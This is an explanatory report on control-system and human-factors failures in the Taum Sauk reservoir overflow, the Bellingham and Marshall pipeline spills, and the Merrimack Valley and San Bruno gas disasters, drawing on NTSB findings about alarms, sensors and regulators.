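The controller stopped the first pump at about 4:40 a.m., when the displayed water level reached the limit set in its program. The second pump kept running, and the water reached the lowest point along the top of the wall between 4:55 and 5:07. An operator at Osage stopped the second pump at 5:15 because the control centre in St. Louis had asked for a manual stop just short of the automatic cut-off. With the water rising at its usual rate of about one foot every 15 minutes, the controller would have stopped the pump four or five minutes later.

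The controller at Taum Sauk followed its program correctly using a false measurement, as gas regulators did in Massachusetts in 2018. Nobody overrode it, whereas at Texas City the operator had taken the level control out of automatic, and at Three Mile Island the crew cut back pumps that had started automatically. The remote operators at Taum Sauk could not have corrected the error from the displayed level, because it came from the same sensors.

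Other readings could have exposed the error. The powerhouse gauge was less precise than the reservoir sensors and worked only when the water was still, but it could still reveal a difference of 4 feet. The rate of filling was another clue. With both pumps running, the level should have risen a foot every six to eight minutes. On 11 December the displayed level rose only 0.17 feet in 20 minutes, when it should have risen nearly 3. On the night of 13 December it fell 1.5 feet in a single minute while both pumps were adding water.

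The control system calculated the rate of change and displayed it, but had no alarm for an implausible value. As at Buncefield, a simple comparison between pumping and level would have detected the fault. The operators also had graphs of the level, but all except one told the panel they had never noticed anything unusual on them. The other operator had once or twice seen the level freeze and had asked someone to reset it.

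### The flood, and who was responsible

The overflowing water hit the crest of the dam at about 25 feet per second and washed away the rock under the wall. Panels of the wall probably toppled, and the sudden flow through the gaps cut an opening about 700 feet wide. The flow peaked at 273,000 cubic feet (7,700 cubic metres) per second, nine times the figure in the station's emergency plan. The Osage operator logged abnormal readings at 5:38, when the reservoir was nearly empty.

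The flood swept away the home of the superintendent of Johnson's Shut-Ins State Park with his family inside. Rescuers found him clinging to a tree and found his wife and three young children up to a quarter of a mile from the house. The children were hospitalized in critical condition with hypothermia and breathing problems, and all recovered. The park drew nearly 250,000 visitors a year, but hardly anyone was there before dawn in December. The night's pumping had almost emptied the lower reservoir, so it caught most of the water before it could reach the town of Lesterville.

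In 2007, the Missouri Public Service Commission blamed AmerenUE's management, criticising the company for running its plants without overall direction and in a way that kept crucial information from being shared, according to Water Power Magazine. The company had by then paid $40 million for the clean-up, Courthouse News reported. Its parent, Ameren, said that everyone involved had meant well. The commission and Ameren may both be right, since each change to the controls had an understandable purpose and nobody was responsible for checking their combined effect.

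Managers had removed the backup probes on the day of the collapse, which could have cast doubt on the evidence about the probes' height. The chairman of the state commission said its investigation indicated that the managers had not intentionally tampered with evidence, the Southeast Missourian reported. The October emails record the same probe positions.

Hendron and colleagues listed the loose sensors, the misplaced probes, the small margin and the lack of visual checks among the primary causes. They ranked the lack of a spillway equally, since a spillway would have carried away the excess water whatever the instruments showed. The dam was also unusually fragile, because its steep rock slopes contained a lot of sand and finer material that washed away easily. Cabin Creek, a pumped-storage reservoir in Colorado from the same period, also had no spillway and was once overfilled by its pumps.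 Its dam survived that overfilling; it was made of cleaner, well-compacted rock and had a gentler slope.

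## Oil pipeline control rooms: Bellingham 1999, Marshall 2010 and Main Pass 2023

Like the staff who ran Taum Sauk's pumps from another power station, oil pipeline controllers rely almost entirely on the numbers on their screens, and some work in a different country from the pipeline. In three American accidents, controllers restarted a leaking pipeline or left it running while signs of trouble were reaching the control room. The pipes failed because of old damage, corrosion or movement of the seabed, so the control rooms mainly affected how much escaped. In Bellingham, Washington, however, the control computers stopped responding shortly before the pipe burst, and the controller could probably have prevented the rupture if they had been working.

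### What a controller can see and do

Pumping stations push the oil along a pipeline, and valves between them can close off a section. Sensors at these sites measure pressure and flow, and a small computer at each site sends the readings to the SCADA system in the control room. According to a *Fact Sheet* on remote control centres from the US pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the readings may arrive every 5 or 15 seconds, or whenever something changes, such as a valve's position. From the desk, a controller can start and stop pumps, open and close valves, and change pressure settings.

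The controller sees nothing of the pipe itself. At Bellingham, the break was between two stations 39 miles apart. A large leak makes the pressure fall, but pressure also changes whenever a pump stops or a delivery moves to another terminal. Many companies therefore use software that calculates a material balance:

leak = oil pumped in − oil delivered − increase in the oil held in the pipe

The last term is the hardest to estimate. Oil compresses slightly and steel stretches, so a pipeline holds more oil at high pressure than at low pressure. The software has to infer the contents from readings taken miles apart, and the estimate is least reliable just after a change in pumping.

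Calculating the balance over a longer period reveals smaller leaks. Line 6B, the Enbridge pipeline that later ruptured in Marshall, Michigan, carried about 11.9 million gallons a day, or 41,000 gallons every five minutes. Suppose the estimate of its contents could be wrong by 5,000 gallons. Over five minutes, a leak would have to exceed 60,000 gallons an hour, about 12% of the flow, to be distinguishable from that error. Over two hours, a leak of 2,500 gallons an hour would be enough, if the flow meters were accurate. Enbridge's software gave separate alarms for periods of 5 minutes, 20 minutes and 2 hours, with the 5-minute alarm indicating the largest leaks.

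The calculation also assumes that the pipe is full of liquid. If the pressure drops too low, some of the oil turns to vapour and forms a bubble, usually where the pipe changes elevation. Controllers call this column separation. When pumping resumes, oil fills the gap before it comes out at the far end, so the instruments show low pressure and more oil going in than coming out, just as they would if the pipe had broken.

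### Why most leak alarms are false

Suppose a pipeline has one serious leak every ten years, and its software detects 95% of such leaks but also gives a false alarm once a week. In ten years there will be about 520 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 real ones. The chance that a given alarm is real is:

real alarms ÷ all alarms = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 520) ≈ 0.0018, or about 1 in 550

If this software checks the balance every five minutes, it makes about 105,000 checks a year and gets 52 of them wrong. It is therefore right 99.95% of the time, which is very accurate by most standards. But because there is no leak during almost all of those checks, even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

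| False alarms | Number in ten years | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One a day | 3,650 | 1 in 3,800 |
| One a week | 520 | 1 in 550 |
| One a month | 120 | 1 in 130 |
| One a year | 10 | 1 in 12 |

Detecting every leak instead of 95% of them would hardly change these figures. Only reducing false alarms would change them much, but raising the alarm threshold to do so means missing smaller leaks or finding them later.

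NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2005), a letter to PHMSA, describes a company whose controllers received 150 to 200 leak alarms a day. After an accident at Gramercy, Louisiana, in 1996, the company reviewed its alarms and cut the number to 60 a day.

A controller who dismissed every alarm in the example would be right more than 99% of the time, but dismissing them all could still be a mistake. If a quick shutdown would prevent $100 million of damage, a 1-in-550 chance of a real leak would justify spending about $180,000 on shutting down. The NTSB accepts that one unnecessary shutdown costs little compared with a large spill, but notes that the costs add up as false alarms become more frequent. Controllers then try to pick out the real alarms and sometimes miss one.

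Controllers usually interpret an alarm by looking for a familiar, harmless cause. The Gramercy controller said he always saw certain leak alarms when he adjusted that part of the line. The real alarm came 11 seconds after one alarm and 4 seconds before another, and he misread it. When it sounded again an hour later, with no other alarms around it, he responded correctly. In the Kingman accident, the controller saw an alarm for a rapid pressure change and waited for the pressure to recover, as it had in the past.

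A second sign of a leak should make a controller much more suspicious. Suppose a particular drop in pressure accompanies 90% of real leaks but only 2% of false alarms. The drop is then 45 times as likely with a real leak as with a false alarm, so seeing it raises the chance of a leak from 1 in 550 to about 1 in 13. The chance rises this much only if the harmless explanation for the alarm does not also account for the low pressure. Column separation accounts for both, which makes it a tempting explanation.

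### Bellingham, 1999: database work on a live control system

On 10 June 1999, a 16-inch pipeline belonging to the Olympic Pipe Line Company burst in Bellingham and released about 237,000 gallons (900 cubic metres) of petrol into a creek that ran through a park. The petrol caught fire about an hour and a half later. Two ten-year-old boys died of burns, and an 18-year-old man drowned after the fumes overcame him. The official account is the NTSB's *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington* (2002).

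A construction company had damaged the pipe in 1994 while working on a water treatment plant. Inspection tools found anomalies there in 1996 and 1997, but Olympic decided not to dig up the pipe to examine it.

The pipeline also had a newer problem at Bayview, a terminal that Olympic had opened downstream in December 1998. A valve at the terminal's inlet closed automatically when the pressure inside rose too high, which protected the terminal but blocked the flow and raised the pressure in the pipeline upstream. The inlet valve closed 41 times in six months. A relief valve at Bayview was unreliable because it was set for a higher pressure than its control mechanism could handle. In tests after the accident, it stayed shut at almost 800 psi, about 150 psi above its setting. Until 10 June, the controllers had always kept the pressure in the pipeline below the level that broke it that day.

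Olympic ran its pipelines from Renton, about 100 miles to the south, using one main SCADA computer and an identical backup. Shortly before 3 p.m., a controller temporarily acting as system administrator began adding records for pump vibration data to the main computer's database. He had no formal training in the SCADA software. The backup automatically copied his changes. Error messages appeared at about 3:10. He checked his records, found nothing wrong and left the room for about 15 minutes without warning the controllers.

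Meanwhile, one controller was switching a delivery from one terminal to another. Pressure began to build, as it normally did, and he responded as usual by trying to start a second pump at an unattended station downstream. At 3:18:58 the command failed. The system had been collecting readings about every 3 seconds, but the interval now lengthened to 30 seconds and then to more than 400, so a pressure reading on the screen could have been nearly seven minutes old.

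The controller telephoned an electrician at another station, who shut down a pump by hand at 3:23, but Bayview still shut down automatically and its inlet valve closed. The pressure just upstream of the valve rose from 215 psi at 3:27 to 1,494 psi at 3:28, and the pipe burst about 23 miles away.

The backup computer took over at about the same time, but it never worked properly. It protected against a hardware fault in the main computer, but gave little protection against a bad record because it copied every change to the database. The new records may therefore have caused both computers to fail.

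The NTSB concluded that the database work had probably caused the slowdown, which started soon after the administrator added the records and ended after his supervisor deleted them. The administrator also noticed a typing error in the records that he said had not been there before. But engineers who repeatedly entered faulty records could not reproduce the slowdown, and a line-by-line check of the software found no fault that explained it. Twenty log files were missing, including the backup computer's log covering the slowdown. All the operators shared one login with full privileges, so nobody could establish who had done what. Investigators found no sign of an intruder, although the system had a dial-in modem and no firewall.

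NTSB found that a controller with responsive computers would probably have prevented the pressure rise. An undamaged pipe would almost certainly have survived it. Consultants calculated that the pressure at the break reached 1,433 psi, slightly below the section's maximum operating pressure of 1,456 psi, and the pipe had held 1,820 psi in a 1966 test. NTSB included the practice of working on the live database in the probable cause, along with the construction damage, the misjudged inspection results, the untested safety devices at Bayview and the failure to deal with the valve closures there.

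The valve at Bayview had closed many times before, and each time the line had restarted without incident. Nothing readily available to the controllers showed that the pipe had burst this time. The SCADA computers had recorded the pressure spike and the sudden fall after it, but Olympic had not yet built a screen to show pressure trends at Bayview. At about 4:00 the control-room supervisor said the line could restart, and the pumps came on at 4:16. The leak-detection software gave an alert at 4:29:22. Ninety seconds later, the controller ordered another pump to start. At about the same time, an Olympic employee on his way home phoned to say he could smell petrol, and by 4:34 valves had closed on both sides of the break.

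The restart accounted for 1,890 of the 5,638 barrels lost, or about a third. The controller and his supervisor declined to speak to NTSB because of a criminal investigation, so their reasons for restarting are unknown. NTSB's 2005 letter lists Bellingham among the accidents in which leak-detection software found a spill quickly, in 13 minutes. That figure matches the time from the restart to the alert. The pipe had burst an hour before the alert, but the software needed at least 15 minutes of good SCADA data to work, and the SCADA computers were unstable until 3:48.

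The NTSB wanted pipeline companies to test database changes on a separate computer before putting them into a live system. Olympic installed such a computer after the accident. Six years later, staff at Taum Sauk were still changing the control program without a formal testing procedure.

### The 2005 study of pipeline control systems

Bellingham was one of several accidents in which controllers had signs of a leak and responded late. NTSB's *Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) in Liquid Pipelines* (2005) examined the 13 hazardous liquid pipeline accidents that the agency had investigated between April 1992 and October 2004. In ten, some aspect of the SCADA system had made the accident more severe. The main problem was that controllers, after recognising a leak, were slow to start limiting its effects.

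The NTSB investigates only a small number of accidents, and a leak that controllers stop within minutes is less likely to become a major case, so the figure of ten out of 13 does not show how often SCADA contributes to pipeline leaks in general. The researchers also surveyed control centres to find out what ordinary control rooms were like, and 87% of those they approached replied. They visited 12 pipeline companies and interviewed 69 people, including controllers, supervisors and SCADA managers.

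NTSB made five recommendations to PHMSA, most of them based on weaknesses that the survey and visits had revealed:

- **Screens.** Companies should follow a standard for SCADA graphics from the American Petroleum Institute, then still in draft. Many screens were cluttered, used too many colours or were hard for colour-blind controllers to read. One company showed the volumes entering and leaving a section together, which helped its controllers spot leaks quickly. BP's operators at Texas City had no such display.
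- **Alarms.** Companies should have a policy for reviewing their alarms. A third of the control centres that answered this question, 26 out of 78, had no plan for doing so, and more than a quarter of companies did not rank alarms by importance.
- **Training.** Controllers should practise recognising leaks, either on a simulator or in exercises without a computer. Only 23 of 91 control centres had a simulator. Most controllers learned on the job, where they might never see a leak.
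- **Fatigue.** The official accident form should ask about controllers' working hours and sleep. Eleven of the 12 companies used rotating 12-hour shifts, but the accident records contained no data from which to judge the effect.
- **Leak detection.** Companies should install computer-based leak detection on every line unless an engineering analysis showed that it was unnecessary.

There was modest evidence that leak-detection software helped. Of 28 pipeline systems with leaks of more than 50,000 gallons, 16 had the software, and it was the first to detect the leak in six cases. Members of the public or other outsiders found two of the leaks on lines with the software and five of the 12 on lines without it. These numbers are small, and the two groups of pipelines may have differed in other ways.

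### Marshall, 2010: seventeen hours of leak alarms

Enbridge's Line 6B had leak-detection software, specialist analysts to interpret its output and a rule for when to stop pumping. On 25 July 2010 the 30-inch pipeline ruptured in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan, and staff did not recognise the rupture for more than 17 hours. NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) puts the spill at 843,444 gallons (3,200 cubic metres) and the clean-up cost at more than $767 million. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil.

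The pipe broke because corrosion and cracks had grown together under its loose protective coating. A 2005 inspection had found six crack-like defects in the section that failed, and Enbridge had not repaired them.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July, 5:58 p.m. | The pipe ruptures in the last minute of a planned shutdown, and three alarms appear almost at once |
| By 6:03 p.m. | A 5-minute leak alarm appears, and an analyst attributes it to column separation |
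| 9:25 p.m. | A resident calls 911 about a strong smell of gas or oil |
| 26 July, 4:04 a.m. | The night shift restarts the line, and leak alarms begin within eight minutes |
| 5:03 a.m. | The night shift stops the line |
| 7:20 to 7:52 a.m. | The night shift runs the line again, with more leak alarms |
| 10:16 a.m. | A regional manager advises against sending someone to look, and accepts a third start |
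| 11:17 a.m. | A gas utility worker phones to report oil in a creek |
| 11:18 a.m. | The control room closes valves on both sides of the rupture |

The first mistake is understandable. The controller, in Edmonton, Alberta, was also running three other pipelines. He was stopping pumps along Line 6B when the alarms appeared, and a shutdown often upsets the pressure. The leak alarm soon cleared, as leak alarms always did once a shutdown stopped the flow, but this seemed to confirm that it had been harmless. However, the pressure at Marshall stayed at zero, and the fairly flat land around the station made column separation less likely there.

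The night-shift leader later said nobody had told him about the leak alarm or the planned restart. Enbridge did not require a written record of the handover. The new controller knew one pumping station was out of service for an inspection, so he expected a difficult start. The closed valves at that station had also disrupted the leak-detection software until an analyst adjusted it, which gave the staff another reason to distrust the alarms.

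Enbridge's procedure required controllers to stop the line if they could not clear a column separation (a vapor bubble in the line) within 10 minutes. The rule was sensible because continued pumping should fill a bubble, so low pressure that persisted could mean the pipe had broken. But one controller had found a draft procedure that allowed extra time for filling the pipe, and a shift leader used it to estimate that filling would take about 20 minutes. After about 20 minutes of pumping, the pressure just downstream of Marshall was still less than 1 psi, but the other shift leader and the analyst told another controller, who was running the line, to continue.

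The pumping lasted about an hour. At the rate the controller gave, 396,000 gallons an hour, even 20 minutes of pumping would have supplied 132,000 gallons, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062. The controller told a colleague there that either the line had drained or "I'm leaking."

The staff stopped the pumps but did not conclude that there was a leak. When a shift leader asked whether the alarm was valid, the analyst called it "false" because the software was unreliable during column separation. This reasoning was circular, because the staff had inferred column separation partly from the low pressure and missing oil, which were also evidence of a leak. The supervisor on call told them to try again. An operator at the receiving terminal later said that he had suggested a leak that morning, but the analyst had dismissed the idea.

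After the second attempt, the controller said that "something about this feels wrong." A controller on the next shift found the previous evening's sharp pressure drop in the stored data. The regional manager was still not convinced, partly because nobody had phoned Enbridge to report a spill. Residents had been calling 911 instead, and firefighters had searched for the source of the smell on the first evening and found nothing.

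The two restarts pumped 683,436 gallons into the broken pipe, or 81% of the total spill. If the staff had recognised the rupture before the first restart, about 160,000 gallons would have escaped.

False alarms help to explain why the first shift dismissed the leak, but not why the night shift restarted the line twice. By 5 a.m. the night shift had seen repeated alarms and almost no pressure, could not account for more than 300,000 gallons of oil, and had passed its own deadline for filling the pipe. The NTSB blamed "pervasive organizational failures" at Enbridge, including inadequate training of control-room staff, which had allowed the rupture to go undetected through two start-ups.

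### The control-room rules and the accidents since

In 2006 Congress required pipeline companies to have a plan for managing human factors in their control rooms. PHMSA proposed detailed rules in 2008 and adopted them in December 2009. Companies did not yet have to comply when Line 6B ruptured seven months later, so the Marshall spill does not show whether the rules work.

PHMSA's final version requires companies to define controllers' responsibilities, give them the information and training they need, manage SCADA alarms and take steps against fatigue. Companies must also consider the control room when they change pipeline equipment, and review reportable accidents to see whether the control room contributed.

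The rules cover most of the subjects in NTSB's 2005 study, although not always in the same way. For example, NTSB had asked for better data on fatigue, while the rules require companies to prevent it. The rules also include the screen standard. Pipeline Performance Group (2019), a consultancy that helps companies comply, reported that regulators had taken enforcement action where a company's plan did not explain how the company would meet that standard. The main gap is leak detection, because the rules regulate how companies manage a control room and do not themselves require every pipeline to have leak-detection software.

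Inspectors can check a written plan more easily than they can check how a controller will respond to ambiguous readings. In one inspection by the Washington Utilities and Transportation Commission (2024), for example, the inspector had to check whether a company's procedures covered a controller's role when responsibilities changed unexpectedly. The inspector marked this satisfactory because a section of the company's plan defined the roles. At Marshall, the written procedures also included the 10-minute limit, but experienced people agreed to exceed it.

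Two later accidents followed a similar pattern. In the first, on 1 October 2021, crude oil leaked into San Pedro Bay, California, from an underwater pipeline that ships' anchors had damaged. The NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* lists the controllers' incorrect response to leak alarms among the safety issues. They decided that the alarms were false and did not shut down the line for 14 hours.

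On 15 November 2023, an 18-inch underwater pipeline in the Main Pass area, off Louisiana, began a leak that released about 1.1 million gallons (4,200 cubic metres) of crude oil, more than the Marshall spill. Third Coast Infrastructure owned the line, and an affiliate operated it. According to NTSB's *Third Coast Infrastructure LLC Crude Oil Release*, the pipeline had moved and a fitting had lost its seal because the company had not dealt with the threat of unstable ground. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in June, when NTSB published its findings, that the industry already knew hurricane-related land movement could endanger pipelines in the area, including this one.

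The operator had noticed a change in pressure, but the controller was unsure whether the SCADA data were accurate and did not shut the system down. For more than 11 hours, the data indicated a leak without triggering an alert. The NTSB said this response contributed to the size of the spill. According to Insurance Journal, the agency estimated the damage at $30 million and found that the spill could have been much smaller if the control room had acted sooner. The leak began in the evening, in winds of about 41 miles an hour, so a passer-by was unlikely to discover it as the utility worker had at Marshall.

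The SCADA system at Main Pass did not have a leak alarm, so false leak alarms cannot explain the delay there. After the accident, the company added one with a tolerance based on past flows and began installing leak-detection software. These changes should help, but as in the earlier calculation, narrowing the tolerance to catch smaller leaks will produce more false alarms.

The San Pedro Bay and Main Pass accidents show that more than a decade of regulation has not settled what a controller should do when the readings suggest a leak but might be wrong. They are not enough to conclude that the control-room rules have failed, because nobody has counted the leaks that controllers caught quickly thanks to better training or clearer alarms. The safest approach is to stop the line and restart it only when someone has shown that it is intact. Enbridge's 10-minute limit required the first of these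 steps. The night shift eventually stopped pumping, but its supervisor then allowed a restart without evidence that the pipe was intact.

Shutting down a pipeline quickly does not always prevent a large spill. On 8 April 2025, the Keystone Pipeline ruptured in North Dakota, about 1,650 feet from a pumping station, according to PHMSA's *Failure Investigation Report* (2026). An employee at the site heard a bang and shut the line down within two minutes, a state official said in AM 920 The Answer's *Preliminary findings show a fatigue crack caused a Keystone Pipeline oil spill*. About 147,000 gallons still escaped. Without the restarts, Bellingham and Marshall would have lost similar amounts, roughly 157,000 and 160,000 gallons, although the pipes and terrain were different.

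## Gas networks that lost their pressure signal: San Bruno 2010 and Merrimack Valley 2018

At Marshall and Main Pass, people had to decide what a low pressure reading meant. In gas networks, much of the response to low pressure is left to automatic valves called regulators, which open when the pressure falls. In two American accidents, regulators lost their pressure signal, opened as if the pressure had dropped, and let in too much gas. In San Bruno, California, on 9 September 2010, a defective pipeline burst under the extra pressure, and eight people died. In the Merrimack Valley, Massachusetts, on 13 September 2018, high-pressure gas reached household stoves and boilers, causing fires and explosions that killed one person and damaged 131 buildings.

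### How a regulator can drive itself fully open

Gas companies move gas through their larger pipes at high pressure, and valves called regulators reduce the pressure before the gas reaches customers. In a common mechanical design, a spring pushes the valve open, and downstream gas pushes it closed by pressing on a flexible diaphragm. The gas reaches the diaphragm through a narrow tube called a sensing line. On large pipelines, an electronic transmitter often measures the pressure instead, and a controller adjusts the valve.

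When customers turn up their heating, the downstream pressure falls and the valve opens further until the pressure recovers. Suppose a regulator has a setpoint of 12 units of pressure. It is 30% open at that pressure and opens by another 10 percentage points for each unit lost:

valve opening = 30% + 10% × (12 − sensed pressure), up to 100%

If the pressure falls to 11, the valve opens to 40%. The extra gas raises the pressure, and the valve starts to close again. This works only if the extra gas also raises the pressure at the sensing point.

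Now suppose the sensing line is attached to a pipe that no longer receives any gas. As that pipe slowly empties, the following happens:

| Sensed pressure | Valve opening | True pressure downstream |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30% | Normal |
| 11 | 40% | Above normal |
| 8 | 70% | Higher still |
| 5 | 100% | Rising towards the supply pressure |
| 0 | 100% | Rising towards the supply pressure |

The true pressure rises, but the regulator senses no pressure, so its valve stays open until someone intervenes. The loose sensors at Taum Sauk were less dangerous in this respect, because the controller would still have stopped the pump, though too late.

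### Merrimack Valley, 2018: sensing lines on an abandoned pipe

Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, a subsidiary of NiSource, supplied the area through cast-iron street mains dating from the early 1900s. Fourteen regulator stations reduced the pressure from about 75 psi to about 0.5 psi (12 inches of water). Household appliances ran at that pressure, so the homes had no regulators of their own. They depended entirely on the stations for protection from the supply pressure, which was about 150 times what the appliances needed.

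The main account is the NTSB's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019). The company was replacing a cast-iron main under South Union Street in Lawrence with a plastic one. Workers laid the plastic main in 2016 and connected it to the network, but left the sensing lines of the Winthrop Avenue regulator station on the old main. This caused no trouble at first because the two mains were still connected and at the same pressure.

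Shortly before 4 p.m. on 13 September 2018, a crew half a mile from the station closed the valves between the mains and cut off the old iron one. The station now fed the plastic main but still sensed the pressure in the iron main. The regulators began to open further when that pressure had dropped by only about a quarter of an inch of water, according to NTSB's *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018), and they eventually opened fully.

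| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:57 p.m. | The company's SCADA system records a sudden rise in pressure |
| 4:04 and 4:05 p.m. | High-pressure alarms appear at the monitoring centre in Columbus, Ohio, at 15.0 and 16.9 inches |
| 4:06 p.m. | The controller in Columbus phones a technician in Massachusetts |
| 4:11 p.m. | A resident makes the first emergency call to Lawrence |
| About 4:30 p.m. | A technician at Winthrop Avenue hears a large flow of gas and shuts off the regulators |
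| 5:19 p.m. | A gauge at a house near the work site shows 2.5 psi, about five times the normal pressure |
| 7:24 p.m. | The company confirms that it has closed the valves that isolate the network |
| 6:27 a.m. the next day | All 14 regulator stations are locked shut |

The controller in Columbus had correct readings, because the SCADA system measured the pressure elsewhere in the network. The controller phoned for help within two minutes of the first alarm, but the centre could only monitor pressures, not open or close valves. The construction crew also saw the pressure climb on a gauge on the plastic main, and a fitting blew off the main into a worker's hand.

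The station was shut off 33 minutes after the first recorded rise in pressure. That stopped the flow of high-pressure gas but did not remove the gas already in the mains, which probably explains the high reading at the house 49 minutes later. The other 13 stations could not remove it either, because a regulator can reduce the flow of gas into a network but cannot draw gas out.

Fires started by gas appliances caused most of the damage. An 18-year-old man died when a house exploded and its chimney fell on the vehicle he was sitting in. Ambulances took 22 people to hospital, and the authorities asked more than 50,000 residents to leave. Most customers waited up to three months to get their gas back.

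### Why the second regulator did not help

Each station had two regulators, one after the other in the same pipe. The first, called the worker, controlled the pressure, and the second, called the monitor, was a backup. Engineers normally set the monitor to a slightly higher pressure than the worker, so it stays open until the pressure rises above normal and then takes over. The NTSB had the Winthrop Avenue regulators tested after the accident, and both worked as designed.

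The arrangement protects against a fault in either regulator, but not against one that affects both:

| Fault | Worker | Monitor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker jams open | Stays open | Senses the rise and closes partway | Pressure slightly high |
| The worker's sensing line breaks | Opens fully | Senses the rise and closes partway | Pressure slightly high |
| Dirt lodges in both valves | Cannot close fully | Cannot close fully | Pressure too high |
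| Both sensing lines are on a dead main | Opens fully | Opens fully | High-pressure gas enters the network |

The two regulators had separate sensing lines, but both lines led to the same main, so cutting off that main was a common-cause failure. A third regulator sensing the same main would have opened too.

Federal rules already required that no single incident, "such as an explosion in a vault or damage by a vehicle", disable both a regulator and its overpressure protection. Under an engineering code, damage to one sensing line should not disable both either. The NTSB found that the station met these requirements. Their examples concern physical damage, but the crew in Lawrence was working half a mile away and damaged nothing at the station.

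The dirt example in the table comes from an incident in January 2018, eight months before the Merrimack Valley accident. Debris on both regulators at a NiSource station in Longmeadow, Massachusetts, let the pressure rise to 2 psi in a network meant for about 0.5 psi. The company therefore had recent evidence from the same state that one problem could make both regulators fail.

Similar sensing-line failures had happened before. In El Paso, Texas, in 1977, a gas company replacing a cast-iron main isolated the section that held its regulators' sensing lines. The regulators opened and sent high-pressure gas to more than 750 customers, though nobody died. In Centralia, Missouri, in 1982, a backhoe tore off a sensing line, and the resulting fires destroyed 12 buildings.

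These were two of seven earlier accidents, going back to 1969, that NTSB had investigated after high-pressure gas entered a low-pressure network. Three others involved operators' errors, and two involved damage or flooding at a regulator station. The deadliest was in Chicago in 1992, when four people died after gas escaped into buildings during routine maintenance on a monitor regulator.

### A known danger missing from the work plan

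In 2014 a crew digging near a regulator station in Frankfort, Kentucky, narrowly missed a sensing line without knowing what it was. The next year NiSource issued a notice warning that if a sensing line broke or was cut off, the regulator would open and might cause a "catastrophic event". But the notice only required crews to consult the department that maintained the regulators if they were digging within 25 feet of a station, and the work in Lawrence was more than 2,000 feet away.

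Some people on the project also knew that the sensing lines had to move. In October 2016 the local construction leader mentioned it in an email to the regulator department, but the recipient later left the company. Nobody wrote the move into the plan, although a contract inspector said he and the construction leader had agreed to discuss it again once the project was further along.

The engineer who prepared the plan had about a year's experience when he was assigned to the project. He relied mainly on electronic maps that did not show sensing lines. Managers in engineering and construction signed the review forms three times. The form had a line for the regulator department's signature, but signing was optional and nobody from that department did. On the day of the accident, the crew followed its instructions exactly.

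NiSource argued that the city's suspension of the work for more than a year contributed to the accident, because nearly all the project staff changed during that time. The NTSB rejected this, saying the same plan would have caused the same accident two years earlier. That is true of the written plan, but in 2016 someone who remembered the sensing lines might have stopped the crew. The delay mattered less than the company's reliance on people's memories for a step that could cause fires across a town if missed.

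A technician waiting at the station could have shut off the gas much sooner. The NTSB's 2018 report states that until about four years earlier, Columbia Gas had required someone to watch the pressure during this kind of work. NiSource denied that the policy had ever existed. After further interviews, the NTSB reported in 2019 that two people remembered technicians watching the pressure during such work, but it found no documents confirming a policy.

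The NTSB gave the probable cause as "weak engineering management" that did not properly plan, review and oversee the project. It listed inadequate overpressure protection as a contributing factor.

### San Bruno, 2010: a power fault and a defective pipe

The pipeline at San Bruno was Line 132, a 30-inch transmission line belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). The company controlled its pressure with electronic sensors and powered valves at the Milpitas Terminal, about 39 miles away. On the afternoon of the accident, workers at the terminal were replacing or modifying parts of the uninterruptible power supply, which keeps the instruments running during a power cut.

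At 5:21 p.m. a short circuit cut the power to devices that measured the pipeline's pressure, according to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates PG&E. NTSB's *Preliminary Report* (2010) puts the supply to the control equipment at about 7 volts instead of 24. The control system treated the lost signals as low pressure, and the regulating valves opened fully. As in Massachusetts, the valves worked as designed. CPUC notes that the Line 132 valve was meant to open fully if it lost its signal.

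A valve that opens when it loses its pressure signal keeps gas flowing to customers, while one that closes could leave a large area without heat. At 7:25 p.m., more than an hour into the San Bruno fire, PG&E's staff were still weighing this risk, and a control-room operator preferred to have mechanics close valves by hand so that as few customers as possible would lose their gas. A controller can also recognise a signal of zero as a fault and hold the valve where it is. In a 2011 letter to PG&E, the NTSB suggested that staff could have locked the valves in position before the electrical work began.

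The work permit did not describe the equipment the work would affect, and its section for the sequence of operations was blank. A technician phoned the control room twice that afternoon with basic questions, such as whether the valves would close if they failed. The workers at Milpitas did not know the valves had opened until the control room phoned them at 5:25. By contrast, when PG&E deliberately raised the pressure to 400 psi in 2008, it used a detailed, step-by-step form.

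Unlike the monitor at Winthrop Avenue, the backup at Milpitas worked. It was a separate valve that needed no electronic signal, so the power fault did not disable it. According to one CPUC account, it held the pressure to about 386 psi; according to another, the peak was at least 396 psi. Line 132 had a specified operating limit of 375 psi and a maximum allowable pressure of 400 psi. The pressure therefore exceeded the operating limit by only about 3% to 6%, whereas in the Merrimack Valley it reached at least five times its normal level.

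The pipe burst anyway at 6:11 p.m. The rupture started in a short section that PG&E had installed in 1956, whose lengthwise seam was only partly welded. The flaw would have been visible at installation, and it had grown since. The escaping gas caught fire, and the fire destroyed 38 homes and damaged 70.

Workers had to close the nearest valves on either side by hand, and PG&E took 95 minutes to isolate the break. The control-room staff had trouble working out which line had broken and where, and nobody was clearly in charge. Two mechanics who had reported for duty without being called drove out and closed the valves. The NTSB concluded that the delay had made the damage worse.

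### How much of San Bruno was a control failure?

NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011) attributes the accident mainly to the defective pipe and the company's failure to find the flaw. Its probable cause has two parts. The first is the poor quality control in 1956 that let PG&E install the defective section, which ruptured during a pressure increase caused by "poorly planned electrical work". The second is the inspection programme that failed to detect and remove the defect. NTSB did not assign percentages, but only one of its eight recommendations to PG&E dealt with planning work like that at Milpitas.

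The pressures support this judgment. The NTSB wanted companies to treat old manufacturing defects as stable only if the pipe had passed a test at 1.25 times its maximum allowable pressure. For Line 132, the test pressure would have been 500 psi, more than 100 psi above the pressure on the day of the accident. Regulators had exempted older pipelines from pressure testing, and the NTSB thought a test would probably have revealed the defect.

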